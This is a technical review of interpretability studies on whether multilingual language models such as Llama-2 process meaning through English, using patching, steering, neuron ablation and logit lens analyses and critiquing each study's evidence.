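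### Patching one translation into another

Dumas and colleagues, whose team includes everyone who wrote the original Llama-2 study, applied activation patching to the 7B version of that model. They ran it on two prompts, copied a hidden state from the first run (the donor) and put it into the same layer of the second (the recipient). Each prompt gives five solved translations and asks for a sixth, but the two differ in both languages and in the concept:

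| | Donor prompt | Recipient prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input language | German | French |
| Target language | Italian | Chinese |
| Concept | book | lemon |
| Correct answer | *libro* | 柠檬 |

The team patched the state at the final quotation mark, one layer at a time. They measured the probability of each concept in each target language over 200 pairs of prompts, with 41 donor concepts and 38 recipient concepts. For the example above, the results correspond to these answers:

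| Layer patched | Answer | Taken from the donor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0–11 | 柠檬, "lemon" in Chinese | nothing |
| 12–16 | *limone*, "lemon" in Italian | the target language |
| 16–31 | *libro*, "book" in Italian | the target language and the concept |

In the middle row, the copied state comes from a prompt about a book, but the model answers with the Italian word for "lemon". At those layers, the state at the quotation mark must already contain the instruction to answer in Italian, but not yet the concept of a book. The later layers can still get the concept of a lemon from *citron* in the recipient prompt. From layer 16, the copied state also contains the concept of a book.

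Layer 16 is halfway through this model, about where Wendler and colleagues saw the English probability begin to climb. English therefore appears under the logit lens at roughly the depth where the concept enters the state, several layers after information about the target language. The lens does not reveal that earlier information, just as it did not reveal the note in the toy model.

Dumas and colleagues also patched the donor state into a prompt that repeats words, such as "king king", so that the model would repeat whatever the state represented. From layer 16, this returned the donor's concept in Italian. The model's later layers can therefore produce Italian from a state at the depth where the logit lens starts to show English. Those layers may have done the translating themselves, so this doesn't show that the state contained an Italian word.

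As a control, the team used donor prompts that had the usual layout but paired random words with random languages, which left nothing to translate. Patching these in up to layer 11 did not lower accuracy, so until then the state at the quotation mark contains nothing about the particular task. It does reflect the layout, because a donor with only a label and a quotation mark lowered accuracy from layer 4 onward. The researchers think the quotation mark comes to signal that the translated word is next.

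The order of the two steps depends on the task. Dumas and colleagues cite Fierro and colleagues (2025), who found the opposite order when models recall facts. Even in translation, the stage that gives *limone* is less pronounced in Llama 3, Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5, which suggests these models work out the language and the concept in overlapping layers.

### Changing the concept but not the language

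The first experiment never produced "book" in Chinese. To get this, the researchers patched the word to be translated instead. They replaced the states at *citron* with those at the last token of *Buch*, the German for "book", at every layer from a chosen one through the last. Patching a single layer might not have been enough, because the concept seems to reach the quotation mark gradually, over layers 16 to 20.

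When the patch began at any layer from 0 to 15, the model's output was 书 ("book"). When it began later, the output was 柠檬 ("lemon"), because the state at the quotation mark already encoded "lemon".

Researchers can therefore change the language of an answer without changing its meaning, and vice versa. A concept space and an English pivot both predict these results. A model that turned *Buch* into "book" could then translate "book" into whichever language the prompt specified.

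### An average over five languages

Dumas and colleagues designed their main test to distinguish between two other hypotheses. The first is that the model represents concepts and languages independently. The second is that concepts and languages are entangled, so the model represents *Buch* as a specifically German version of the concept and needs a separate procedure for each pair of languages.

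They took five donor prompts about the same concept, with German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian as input languages and a different target language for each. They averaged the states at the word to be translated and patched the average into the French-to-Chinese prompt. If each state is the sum of a concept and a language, then:

average = book + average of the five languages

The concept is still present after averaging. The researchers expected that if the states were entangled, the five versions would interfere and lower the probability of the right answer. Instead, the average gave "book" in Chinese a higher probability than a single donor did. They found the same improvement in Llama-2-70B, Llama 3, Mistral-7B, Qwen 1.5 and Aya-23.

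They compare this to a majority vote. If each state had the same error as the Dutch steering vector in the earlier invented example, its cosine with the concept would be 0.85. Averaging five such states would raise the cosine to 0.96 if their errors were at right angles to each other. As a control, they averaged over five sets of examples that all translated from German into Italian, and the probability did not rise, so the benefit comes from using several languages rather than several prompts.

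However, the result is harder to interpret because Chinese is both one of the five input languages and the language of the answer, so a fifth of the average comes from the word that the model has to produce. Entangled states also need not interfere with one another when averaged. If the average contained a weak version of each language's "book", five separate translation procedures could each contribute a little to the same Chinese answer.

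A further experiment avoids the first problem. The researchers patched averaged states into prompts that ask for a definition and include solved examples, such as "Fruit with red or yellow or green skin" for an apple. For definitions in English, none of the donor prompts used English. A separate model compared the resulting definitions with dictionary definitions, and they scored about as well as definitions from ordinary prompting, or better. Averages over several languages did slightly better than states from one language.

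These results make it unlikely that Llama-2 keeps a completely separate version of each concept for each input language. They don't separate a concept space from an English pivot:

| Result | Shared concepts | English words | A separate version for each language |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The target language changes alone | predicted | predicted | possible |
| The concept changes alone | predicted | predicted | possible |
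| An average over languages still works | predicted | predicted | unlikely |

If the model had turned all five input words into "book" by the middle layers, the average would be "book". This explanation is also consistent with the improvement, because the model might translate some languages into English more reliably than others.

A donor prompt that starts from English would be more informative. If the model needs the English word, the state for an English "book" already contains it, so averaging over other languages should not work better. If the average did work better, that would be evidence against the model needing English words. If the English donor worked better, the result would be ambiguous, because a model trained mostly on English may also represent the concept more accurately when it starts from an English word.

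The concepts in these tests are also all simple and picturable. Dumas and colleagues mention *Waldeinsamkeit*, a German word for the feeling of being alone in the woods, as the kind of concept they did not study. Such words would be a harder test of the idea that models pivot through English, because English has no single word for the model to pass through.

### Translations and next words in running text

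Comparing whole sentences is a broader test of whether languages share a space. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* takes its name from a theory in neuroscience that a hub in the brain combines meaning from separate regions for sight, hearing and so on. It proposes that languages share a similar hub in the middle layers of language models. In those layers, English sentences and their Chinese translations stood out most clearly from unrelated pairs. The raw cosine similarity between translations rose above 0.8. The researchers added "This represents", or its Chinese equivalent, to the end of each sentence because they had noticed that models tend to return to their dominant language after a complete sentence, which would have distorted the comparison.

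The hypothesis also predicts that when a mostly English model reads Chinese, the state lies closer to the next word in English than in Chinese. The team tested this in Llama-3-8B on 1,000 passages from Chinese Wikipedia. In the early layers, neither word was more probable than chance. After layer 17, the English word was substantially more probable than the Chinese one, and it remained more probable until layer 31 of 32.

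Unlike Schut and colleagues' match rates, these curves show the order in which English and Chinese appear. However, they cover only words that are a single token in Llama-3's vocabulary and have a suitable dictionary translation. In a short Chinese sentence meaning "Today is a happy day", only the word for "today" meets both conditions.

### Steering Spanish and Chinese text with English words

The similarity and lens results come from reading hidden states without changing them, so the team also steered the models. They subtracted the hidden state for "Bad" from the one for "Good" at layer 17, multiplied the difference by 5, and added the result at the same layer at the beginning of a Spanish or Chinese text. They reversed the subtraction to make the continuation more negative. They repeated the test with the Spanish words *Bueno* and *Malo* and the Chinese words 好 and 坏.

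A classifier scored how positive the continuations of 1,000 texts in each language were. The table gives the averages for Llama-3, with standard deviations over ten runs:

| Text and steering words | More negative | No steering | More positive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spanish text, Spanish words | 0.125 ± 0.034 | 0.143 ± 0.022 | 0.175 ± 0.035 |
| Spanish text, English words | 0.139 ± 0.026 | 0.143 ± 0.022 | 0.159 ± 0.026 |
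| Chinese text, Chinese words | 0.152 ± 0.040 | 0.178 ± 0.030 | 0.153 ± 0.034 |
| Chinese text, English words | 0.161 ± 0.029 | 0.178 ± 0.030 | 0.179 ± 0.032 |

These numbers don't support the claim in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* that steering across languages is consistently successful. English words changed the score by at most 0.017, less than one standard deviation. If the ten runs are independent, the clearest of the four English effects is about 1.5 standard errors from zero. The Chinese words for "good" made Chinese text more negative. English words worked about as well as words in the language of the text partly because neither had much effect.

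One result for Llama-2 is clearer. The direction taken from English words lowered the score of Spanish continuations from 0.144 to 0.097 (standard deviations 0.014 and 0.024), while the direction taken from Spanish words left it almost unchanged at 0.143. An English direction can evidently influence Spanish output, at least in that model.

Arithmetic gave much larger effects. An earlier version of *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* used English number words to change how a model completes "4=1+". An intervention counted as successful if the model wrote 2 instead of 3 and then added "+1" to make the equation correct. At the best intervention strength, this happened in more than 90% of 846 cases. The correction is limited evidence, because the equation is visibly incomplete once the model has written "4=1+2". The interventions were also at layer 25 of Llama-3 and layer 30 of Llama-2, close to the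 output in these 32-layer models.

English vectors also changed how Llama-2 continued up to 67% of the tested calls to a Python function. They made the image model Chameleon get a colour wrong in more than 80% of cases at the layer where they were most effective.

For those two tests, the team used the English words' vectors from the unembedding matrix. They avoided this for Spanish and Chinese because the difference between the output vectors for "Good" and "Bad" might be close to the difference for *Bueno* and *Malo*. The steering could then succeed without any shared space in the middle layers. Using hidden states avoids that problem, but the steering could still succeed because of a sentiment direction that isn't specific to any language.

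### Neurons that move states in and out

If languages share a region in the middle layers, something has to move hidden states into it and out again. In *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, Tezuka and Inoue (2025) looked for neurons that do this in Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Aya Expanse-8B, using Japanese, Korean, Dutch and Italian.

These neurons belong to the feed-forward part of each layer. Neuron i has an activation αᵢ, which depends on the input, and a fixed vector vᵢ. The feed-forward part adds the sum of all αᵢvᵢ to the hidden state, so each neuron moves it along one fixed line.

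The researchers averaged the states of 1,000 sentences to find a centre for each language at each layer. For the centre of the shared region, they took the midpoint between a language's own centre and the English one. They then scored every neuron by how much it alone moved states towards the desired centre:

score = average over sentences of [cos(h + αᵢvᵢ, centre) − cos(h, centre)]

Here h is the hidden state just before the feed-forward part. Tezuka and Inoue searched layers 1 to 20 for neurons that move states towards the shared centre, which we call entry neurons. They searched layers 21 to 32 for exit neurons, which move states towards the centre of a particular language. They kept the top 1,000 of each kind for each language, about 0.2% of the model's neurons.

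Languages share more of their entry neurons than of their exit neurons. In Llama-3, 75% of the combined Dutch and Italian entry neurons were common to both languages, compared with 51% of the exit neurons. For Japanese and Dutch, the figures were 39% and 23%. Most exit neurons are in the final layer.

### What happens when the neurons are off

Tezuka and Inoue set the entry neurons' activations to zero and tested the models on sentences they had not used to find those neurons. The gap in similarity between pairs of translations and pairs of unrelated sentences shrank sharply, although some of it remained for Dutch and Italian. Switching off 1,000 random neurons from the same layers had almost no effect.

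They then asked the models factual questions. The table covers questions on which a model originally scored above 0.5. A score of 1 means the answer has exactly the same words as the reference. The last column compares the average hidden state at layer 20 before and after they switched off the entry neurons.

| Model and language | Original score | Change, entry neurons off | Change, random neurons off | Cosine with original state |
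| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3, Japanese | 0.66 | −0.15 | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Llama-3, Korean | 0.64 | −0.06 | −0.01 | 0.06 |
| Llama-3, Dutch | 0.64 | −0.41 | −0.03 | −0.09 |
| Llama-3, Italian | 0.64 | −0.49 | −0.04 | −0.15 |
| Mistral, Japanese | 0.68 | −0.06 | −0.01 | 0.88 |
| Mistral, Korean | 0.68 | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.83 |
| Mistral, Dutch | 0.72 | −0.13 | −0.01 | 0.85 |
| Mistral, Italian | 0.72 | −0.21 | −0.02 | 0.84 |

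The neurons are clearly important, but it is less clear that they matter because they move states into a shared region. If that were the reason, Japanese and Korean should depend most on entry neurons, because they start furthest from English. Yet they lost the least in both models, while Dutch and Italian, which are already close to English in the first layers, lost the most. Differences between the languages' question sets may explain part of this.

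The last column suggests general damage in Llama-3. With 0.2% of its neurons off, the average state at layer 20 has almost nothing in common with the original. In longer writing tasks, the same change made Llama-3 produce gibberish in every language. One possible reason is that a few extreme coordinates dominate the cosine, as in Pythia 12B, and that the score selects the neurons that create them. Turning off the same neurons during English questions would help test whether the damage is general, since the states for English text shouldn't need to move far to reach an English-centred region.

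Tezuka and Inoue found more specific evidence by turning off the exit neurons. Llama-3 then often produced gibberish, but sometimes it answered the question coherently in a different language, such as English. Mistral switched from Italian to English in at least one case. We would expect these switches if the model had worked out the content of its answer but failed to put it into the right language.

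In Aya, a Japanese prompt could also lead to an answer in Chinese, which is hard to explain if the model had a finished English answer before the exit neurons acted. But the Japanese exit neurons may overlap with those that help produce Chinese, so an answer that was originally closer to English could still have come out in Chinese. The evidence is also anecdotal, since the researchers judged 50 texts per language themselves and used machine translation for Dutch, Korean and Italian, which they don't speak well.

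The search for these neurons can't show whether the shared region is English, because Tezuka and Inoue assumed that it was English when they defined its centre. Repeating the search with the midpoint between Japanese and Dutch as the centre would test the assumption. If it found mostly the same entry neurons, English would not be essential to the result.

### A shared space that still lies nearer to English

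Models trained without English also develop features that languages share, so a shared region does not have to be English. But in Llama-2 or Llama-3, the region could still lie closer to English words than to words in other languages, even if it is shared and influences the output. Patching and averaging would work whether or not the region is closer to English.

In the toy model, the middle state for *fleur* is (2, 0, 1) if it represents a concept without a language, and (2, −1, 1) if it represents an English word. To reach the Chinese answer at (2, 2, 1), the later layers add 2 to the language coordinate in the first case and 3 in the second. Patching in another concept has the same effect on the answer in both cases, and so does averaging over input languages.

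A more decisive intervention would remove the lean towards English without changing the concept or the instruction to answer in Chinese. In the second version of the toy model, this changes the middle state to (2, 0, 1). The later layers still add 3, so the final state is (2, 3, 1). The answer is still "花", so it doesn't depend on the lean towards English, even though that lean is real.

A model that looks up the Chinese word from the English one would fail under the same intervention. To rule out general damage as the cause, researchers could instead remove an equally large component along the direction for a language that appears nowhere in the prompt, such as Finnish. If removing the English component hurt French-to-Chinese translation much more, that would be good evidence that the model uses the English component to translate.

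## Wrong answers and the step from English to the target language

Errors are another way to test whether the later layers depend on the English stage. If a model works out its answer in or near English and then translates it into the target language, the translation should sometimes fail. The right answer would then appear in English in the middle layers but not in the output.

In *Lost in Multilinguality*, Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) looked for this pattern in factual questions. Their dataset, KLAR, has 2,619 facts in 17 languages, covering 20 relations such as capitals, official languages and religions. Each prompt is a question followed by "The answer is:". They tested Llama-2-7B in 12 of the languages and the smallest BLOOM model in seven, and counted an answer as correct only if the whole answer was right, not just its first token. Llama-2 got 81% of the facts right in English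 and 54% in Chinese.

### The capital of Canada, asked in Chinese

When the question about Canada's capital is in Chinese, Llama-2 answers 多伦多 ("Toronto"). Wang and colleagues use this example to illustrate three stages, which they located by comparing hidden states across languages at the last token of the prompt:

- Around layer 9, questions about different relations (the capital of Canada, the official language of Spain) become much less similar. The state now reflects that the question asks for a capital.
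- From layer 12, questions about different capitals also separate, so the state reflects the particular answer.
- At layer 28 of 32, even the same question in two languages becomes much less similar, which suggests that the model is moving to the target language.

The logit lens results are consistent with this. When Llama-2 answers a question correctly, the right answer rises in the ranking from about layer 12 in both English and the target language. From layer 28, the English word falls while the target-language word keeps rising. In the Canadian example, the middle layers decode to "Ottawa", but the last layers produce 多伦多 (Toronto) instead of 渥太华 (Ottawa).

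Wang and colleagues call this a failed language transition, but "Toronto" is a different answer to the question, not a mistranslation of "Ottawa". The same is true of the two errors they plot layer by layer: The Hague instead of Amsterdam in Spanish, and Berlin instead of Bonn as the capital of West Germany in Chinese. In all three cases the wrong answer is a city with close ties to the country. The last layers may be combining the answer from the middle layers with a separate guess, based on which cities are associated with the country in Chinese or Spanish text. Token frequency could also contribute to the Canadian error, because 多 is a very common character and 渥 is a rare one.

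Researchers could help separate these explanations by swapping the English answer in the middle layers, as Gurnee and colleagues did with "big" and "long". If they replaced "Ottawa" with "Montreal" and the model still answered 多伦多 ("Toronto"), the error would not depend on the English word.

### How many errors lose a right answer

Wang and colleagues say that the right English answer often ranks first in the middle layers of these failed runs, but they don't say how often, and their curves only show ranks averaged over all the questions. They also set out to study errors on questions that the model answers correctly in English. This leaves out facts that the model doesn't know in any language, which makes late failures look more common than they are among all errors.

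*Paths Not Taken* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does give a rate, based on tests of Llama-3.2-3B on 477 facts in six languages, or 2,862 prompts. *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis* (Bafna, Li and colleagues, 2025) does the same for single-word translation, with 400 words, three source languages and 36 target languages.

| Study | Task | Model | Errors with the right answer in an earlier layer |
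| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lu and colleagues | factual questions | Llama-3.2-3B | 22% |
| Bafna and colleagues | word translation | Aya-23-8B | 50% |
| Bafna and colleagues | word translation | Llama-3.1-8B | 59% |

The first row counts only English answers that rank first around layer 21. Llama-3.2-3B answered 21% of the prompts correctly, so it reached the right answer in English but then gave a wrong final answer on about 17% of all prompts, and never reached the right English answer on about 62%. This model fails much more often at finding the fact than at translating it. The 62% may be too high because the logit lens misses any answer that the unembedding matrix does not decode.

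Results from the same study hint that the model can answer correctly without a visible English stage. When the lens showed the correct English answer, the final answer was correct in 39.6% of cases. If that rate, which comes from a test set, holds for all the prompts, about 11% of them had a correct English answer followed by a correct final one. Almost half of the correct final answers would then have occurred without the English word first ranking at the top in the lens.

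Bafna and colleagues use a more generous count, accepting the right word or a synonym at any earlier layer and in any language except the source. Although the instructions were always in English, English accounts for only 31% of the correct middle-layer words in Aya and 49% in Llama, so the correct words these models lose are often in other languages.

The share of errors with a right answer in an earlier layer is highest for languages with little training data, reaching 91% for Llama's translations from Spanish to Marathi. The simplest explanation is that Llama has learned the Spanish word but not the Marathi one. That gap could cause the same errors even if Llama didn't pass through English.

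### Skipping the last layers

Wang and colleagues tried to repair the last step by bypassing it. They replaced the end of the network, from layer 30 of Llama-2, with one linear map for each language:

final state ≈ W · h₃₀ + b

W is the average derivative of the final state with respect to the state at layer 30, multiplied by a factor chosen for each language. The map therefore closely resembles the Jacobian lens, with a bias vector added. It was fitted on 25 correctly answered questions per relation.

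| Llama-2-7B | Original accuracy | With the shortcut | Gain (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average of 12 languages | 71.5% | 76.1% | 4.6 |
| English | 81.4% | 85.1% | 3.7 |
| Spanish | 78.4% | 81.2% | 2.7 |
| Japanese | 63.1% | 70.5% | 7.4 |
| Chinese | 53.9% | 61.4% | 7.5 |

If the last layers translate badly, we would expect the large gains seen for Japanese and Chinese. But the shortcut evidently does something besides repairing translation, because answers in English need no translation and English gained more than Spanish, Catalan, Hungarian or Dutch. In BLOOM, where the average rose from 43.2% to 51.7%, English gained the most of all seven languages.

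The shortcut may partly work by favouring typical answers, which the bias vector can do regardless of the question. Questions about continents have few possible answers, and the shortcut raised BLOOM's accuracy on them from 19% to 56%. The gains may also be somewhat inflated, because Wang and colleagues evaluated the shortcut on the whole dataset, including the questions they had used to fit it.

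Lu and colleagues added a steering vector at layer 21, pointing from factual prompts towards prompts that ask for a translation. With this vector, 67.7% of correct English answers led to a correct final answer, up from 39.6%. A second vector, taken from prompts with five solved examples and added at layer 3, made the correct English answer appear more often. Together, the two vectors raised accuracy by 19 points on average and by almost 38 points in the weakest language.

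These interventions show that the model can often produce the right word with help, but they don't show how the vectors help. The translation prompts call for a single word, while the factual prompts are unfinished sentences that can continue in several ways, so the first vector might improve the translation itself or make the model name the answer at once. Putting the five examples in the prompt worked better than both vectors combined.

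### Is processing in English more accurate?

A model could also go wrong because its middle layers work in the language of the question instead of English. In *Understanding Cross-Lingual Inconsistency in Large Language Models*, Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025) argue that this makes answers less accurate and less consistent between languages. They tested three sizes each of Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 on multiple-choice questions from Belebele (reading comprehension in 122 languages), mMMLU (exam questions in 15) and mHellaSwag (everyday situations in 10). They counted two languages as consistent if the model ranked the answer choices in the same order in both.

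At every fourth layer, they used the logit lens to compare the probability of each answer choice in the prompt's language with that of its English translation. The English versions were more probable in the middle layers of Gemma 2B, Gemma 9B and Qwen 3B. In the larger models, the prompt's language was more probable through much of the network, for example from layer 22 in Gemma 27B. The probabilities of the English choices usually identified the right answer more accurately.

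They then checked whether languages that lean away from English under the lens are also less consistent with the other languages. This table shows the correlations for Qwen 2.5, with one data point per language:

| Model | Belebele | mMMLU | mHellaSwag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.2 | −0.6 | −0.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.0 | −0.4 | −0.9 |

Most of the correlations are negative, as Lim and colleagues predicted, but tokenisation could produce the same pattern. Lim and colleagues score answers token by token, as Zhong and colleagues did, but then adjust for the answer's length. Suppose a model gives a one-token English word a probability of 10%, and the same word in Yoruba has three tokens with probabilities of 10%, 90% and 90%. The first token is equally hard to predict in both languages, but the Yoruba word averages 43% per token with a geometric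 mean, or 63% with an arithmetic mean. The model would then seem to favour English less in languages whose words split into many tokens. These are often the languages with the least training data, where we would expect worse and less consistent answers anyway.

Another possible explanation for why larger models lean further from English is that they keep text from the prompt more available for copying. The prompt lists the answer choices in its own language and asks only for a letter, so the text that the lens scores is already in the prompt, while its English translation is not. Copying would raise the text's probability without showing that the models reason in that language. The larger models are also more accurate overall, so the relation between accuracy and distance from English seen across languages does not hold across models.

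Steering provides evidence that doesn't depend on the lens. Lim and colleagues computed a steering vector towards English from 50 translated questions and added it when the model answered new ones. This made Gemma 2B's answers more accurate and more consistent with those it gave in English, while the opposite vector lowered accuracy. Larger models gained little. In Qwen 32B, steering towards English could increase consistency while lowering accuracy on two of the three tests.

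States that resemble those for English questions therefore help small models. But the vector contains everything that differs between the two versions of a question, including how well the model has understood the question, so the gain doesn't require the model to use English words.

### Right answers in the wrong language

Sometimes a model gives the right answer in the wrong language. *LinguaMap* (Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues, ICLR 2026) distinguishes this failure from a wrong answer in the right language, and scores correctness and language independently in Qwen-3-32B and BLOOM-7.1B.

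When the whole prompt was in one language, Qwen got 52% of the exam questions right but used the intended language in only 45% of its replies. When the instructions were in English and only the question was in another language, accuracy was 61% and the share of replies in the intended language fell to 8%. At least 52% of the replies were therefore correct but in the wrong language. On maths problems, the same calculation gives at least 50%. It is debatable whether all of these count as failures, because English is a reasonable choice when the instructions are in English.

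To see where the language changes, Tamo and colleagues took the logit lens's top token at each layer for every token the model wrote, joined these top tokens into words, and ran a language classifier on the words. English dominated in Qwen-3-32B until layer 55, after which the intended language became more probable but did not become fully dominant. In BLOOM, English stayed below 10%, and Arabic, Hindi and Japanese scored between 40% and 100% in the first ten layers.

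Both results have simpler explanations than a latent language. Qwen wrote many of its replies in English, and the lens should show English when a model is about to write an English word. Plotting only the replies in the intended language would remove this problem. Belrose and colleagues found that in a smaller version of BLOOM, the logit lens often returns the input token, which could account for the early Arabic and Hindi.

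The team then trained only Qwen's last two layers, about 5% of its parameters, on business questions with worked answers in five languages. The table shows the effect on other exam subjects, with English instructions and questions in another language:

| Layers trained | Replies in the intended language | Correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 8.4% | 60.5% |
| All | 99.9% | 78.8% |
| Last two | 99.6% | 74.4% |
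| Randomly chosen | 98.3% | 1.7% |

Training two layers works almost as well as training the whole model, which is useful in practice but is weaker evidence that the last layers control the model's language. They are next to the output, so training them could change the language of a reply no matter where the preference for English arose. Training random layers also fixed the language here, but it ruined the answers. Such a severe failure suggests that the training settings did not suit those layers, which makes them a poor control.

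Accuracy also rose by 14 points when only the last two layers were trained, so the training did more than switch the language. The worked answers may have taught Qwen to set out its reasoning before answering. The middle layers were frozen and come before the trained ones, so their states for a given text could not have changed. Tamo and colleagues nevertheless treat the fact that these layers looked the same afterwards as evidence that the training left the model's reasoning intact.

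### Does a steady latent language help?

Ozaki and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?*, tested whether models do better when their latent language stays the same from layer to layer. They tested three small models (LLM-jp-3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3), each with 1 to 1.8 billion parameters, on single-word translation and questions about countries. To disturb the latent language, they put passages about Japanese, Chinese or English-speaking culture before the question, filling 20% to 100% of the model's maximum input length.

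Their consistency score uses logit lens readings from the second half of the network. For each language, it averages how much the lens's distribution changes from one layer to the next, counting only the steps that end at a layer where another language has the highest probability. Layers where the language has more probability get more weight. The model's score is the lowest of these, and the language with that score counts as its latent language. A low score is supposed to mean high consistency, so if consistency improves accuracy, the score should correlate negatively with accuracy.

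The table shows four of the results for questions about countries, all asked in English:

| Model and language of the added text | Score, 20% to 100% | Accuracy, 20% to 100% | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLM-jp-3, English | 0.10 to 0.13 | 22% to 17% | −0.97 |
| LLM-jp-3, Chinese | 0.04 to 0.13 | 10% to 12% | −0.05 |
| Qwen2.5, Japanese | 0.09 to 0.09 | 31% to 27% | −0.94 |
| Gemma 3, English | 0.02 to 0.02 | 29% to 12% | +0.98 |

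Ozaki and colleagues conclude that a consistent latent language is not always necessary for good performance. The correlations are weak evidence either way. Each is based on only five lengths of added text, and any two quantities that steadily rise or fall as a prompt gets longer will be strongly correlated. In the last two rows, the scores are the same to two decimal places, so the correlations reflect tiny differences. Qwen and Gemma also had near-zero accuracy on many of the Japanese and Chinese questions, which left almost no variation in accuracy to correlate with anything.

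The score is also a doubtful measure of consistency. It is undefined for a language that is on top at every layer, which is the most consistent case possible. And it leaves out the steps that end with a language on top, so the language with the lowest score is not necessarily the one the lens shows most often.

The second row is better evidence for their conclusion. As the Chinese text grew from 20% to 40% of the maximum length, the latent language assigned to LLM-jp-3 switched from Japanese to English and the score tripled, while accuracy stayed at 10%. But the added text changes the length, topic and instructions of the prompt as well as its language, so even a clear drop in accuracy would not have shown that the latent language caused it.
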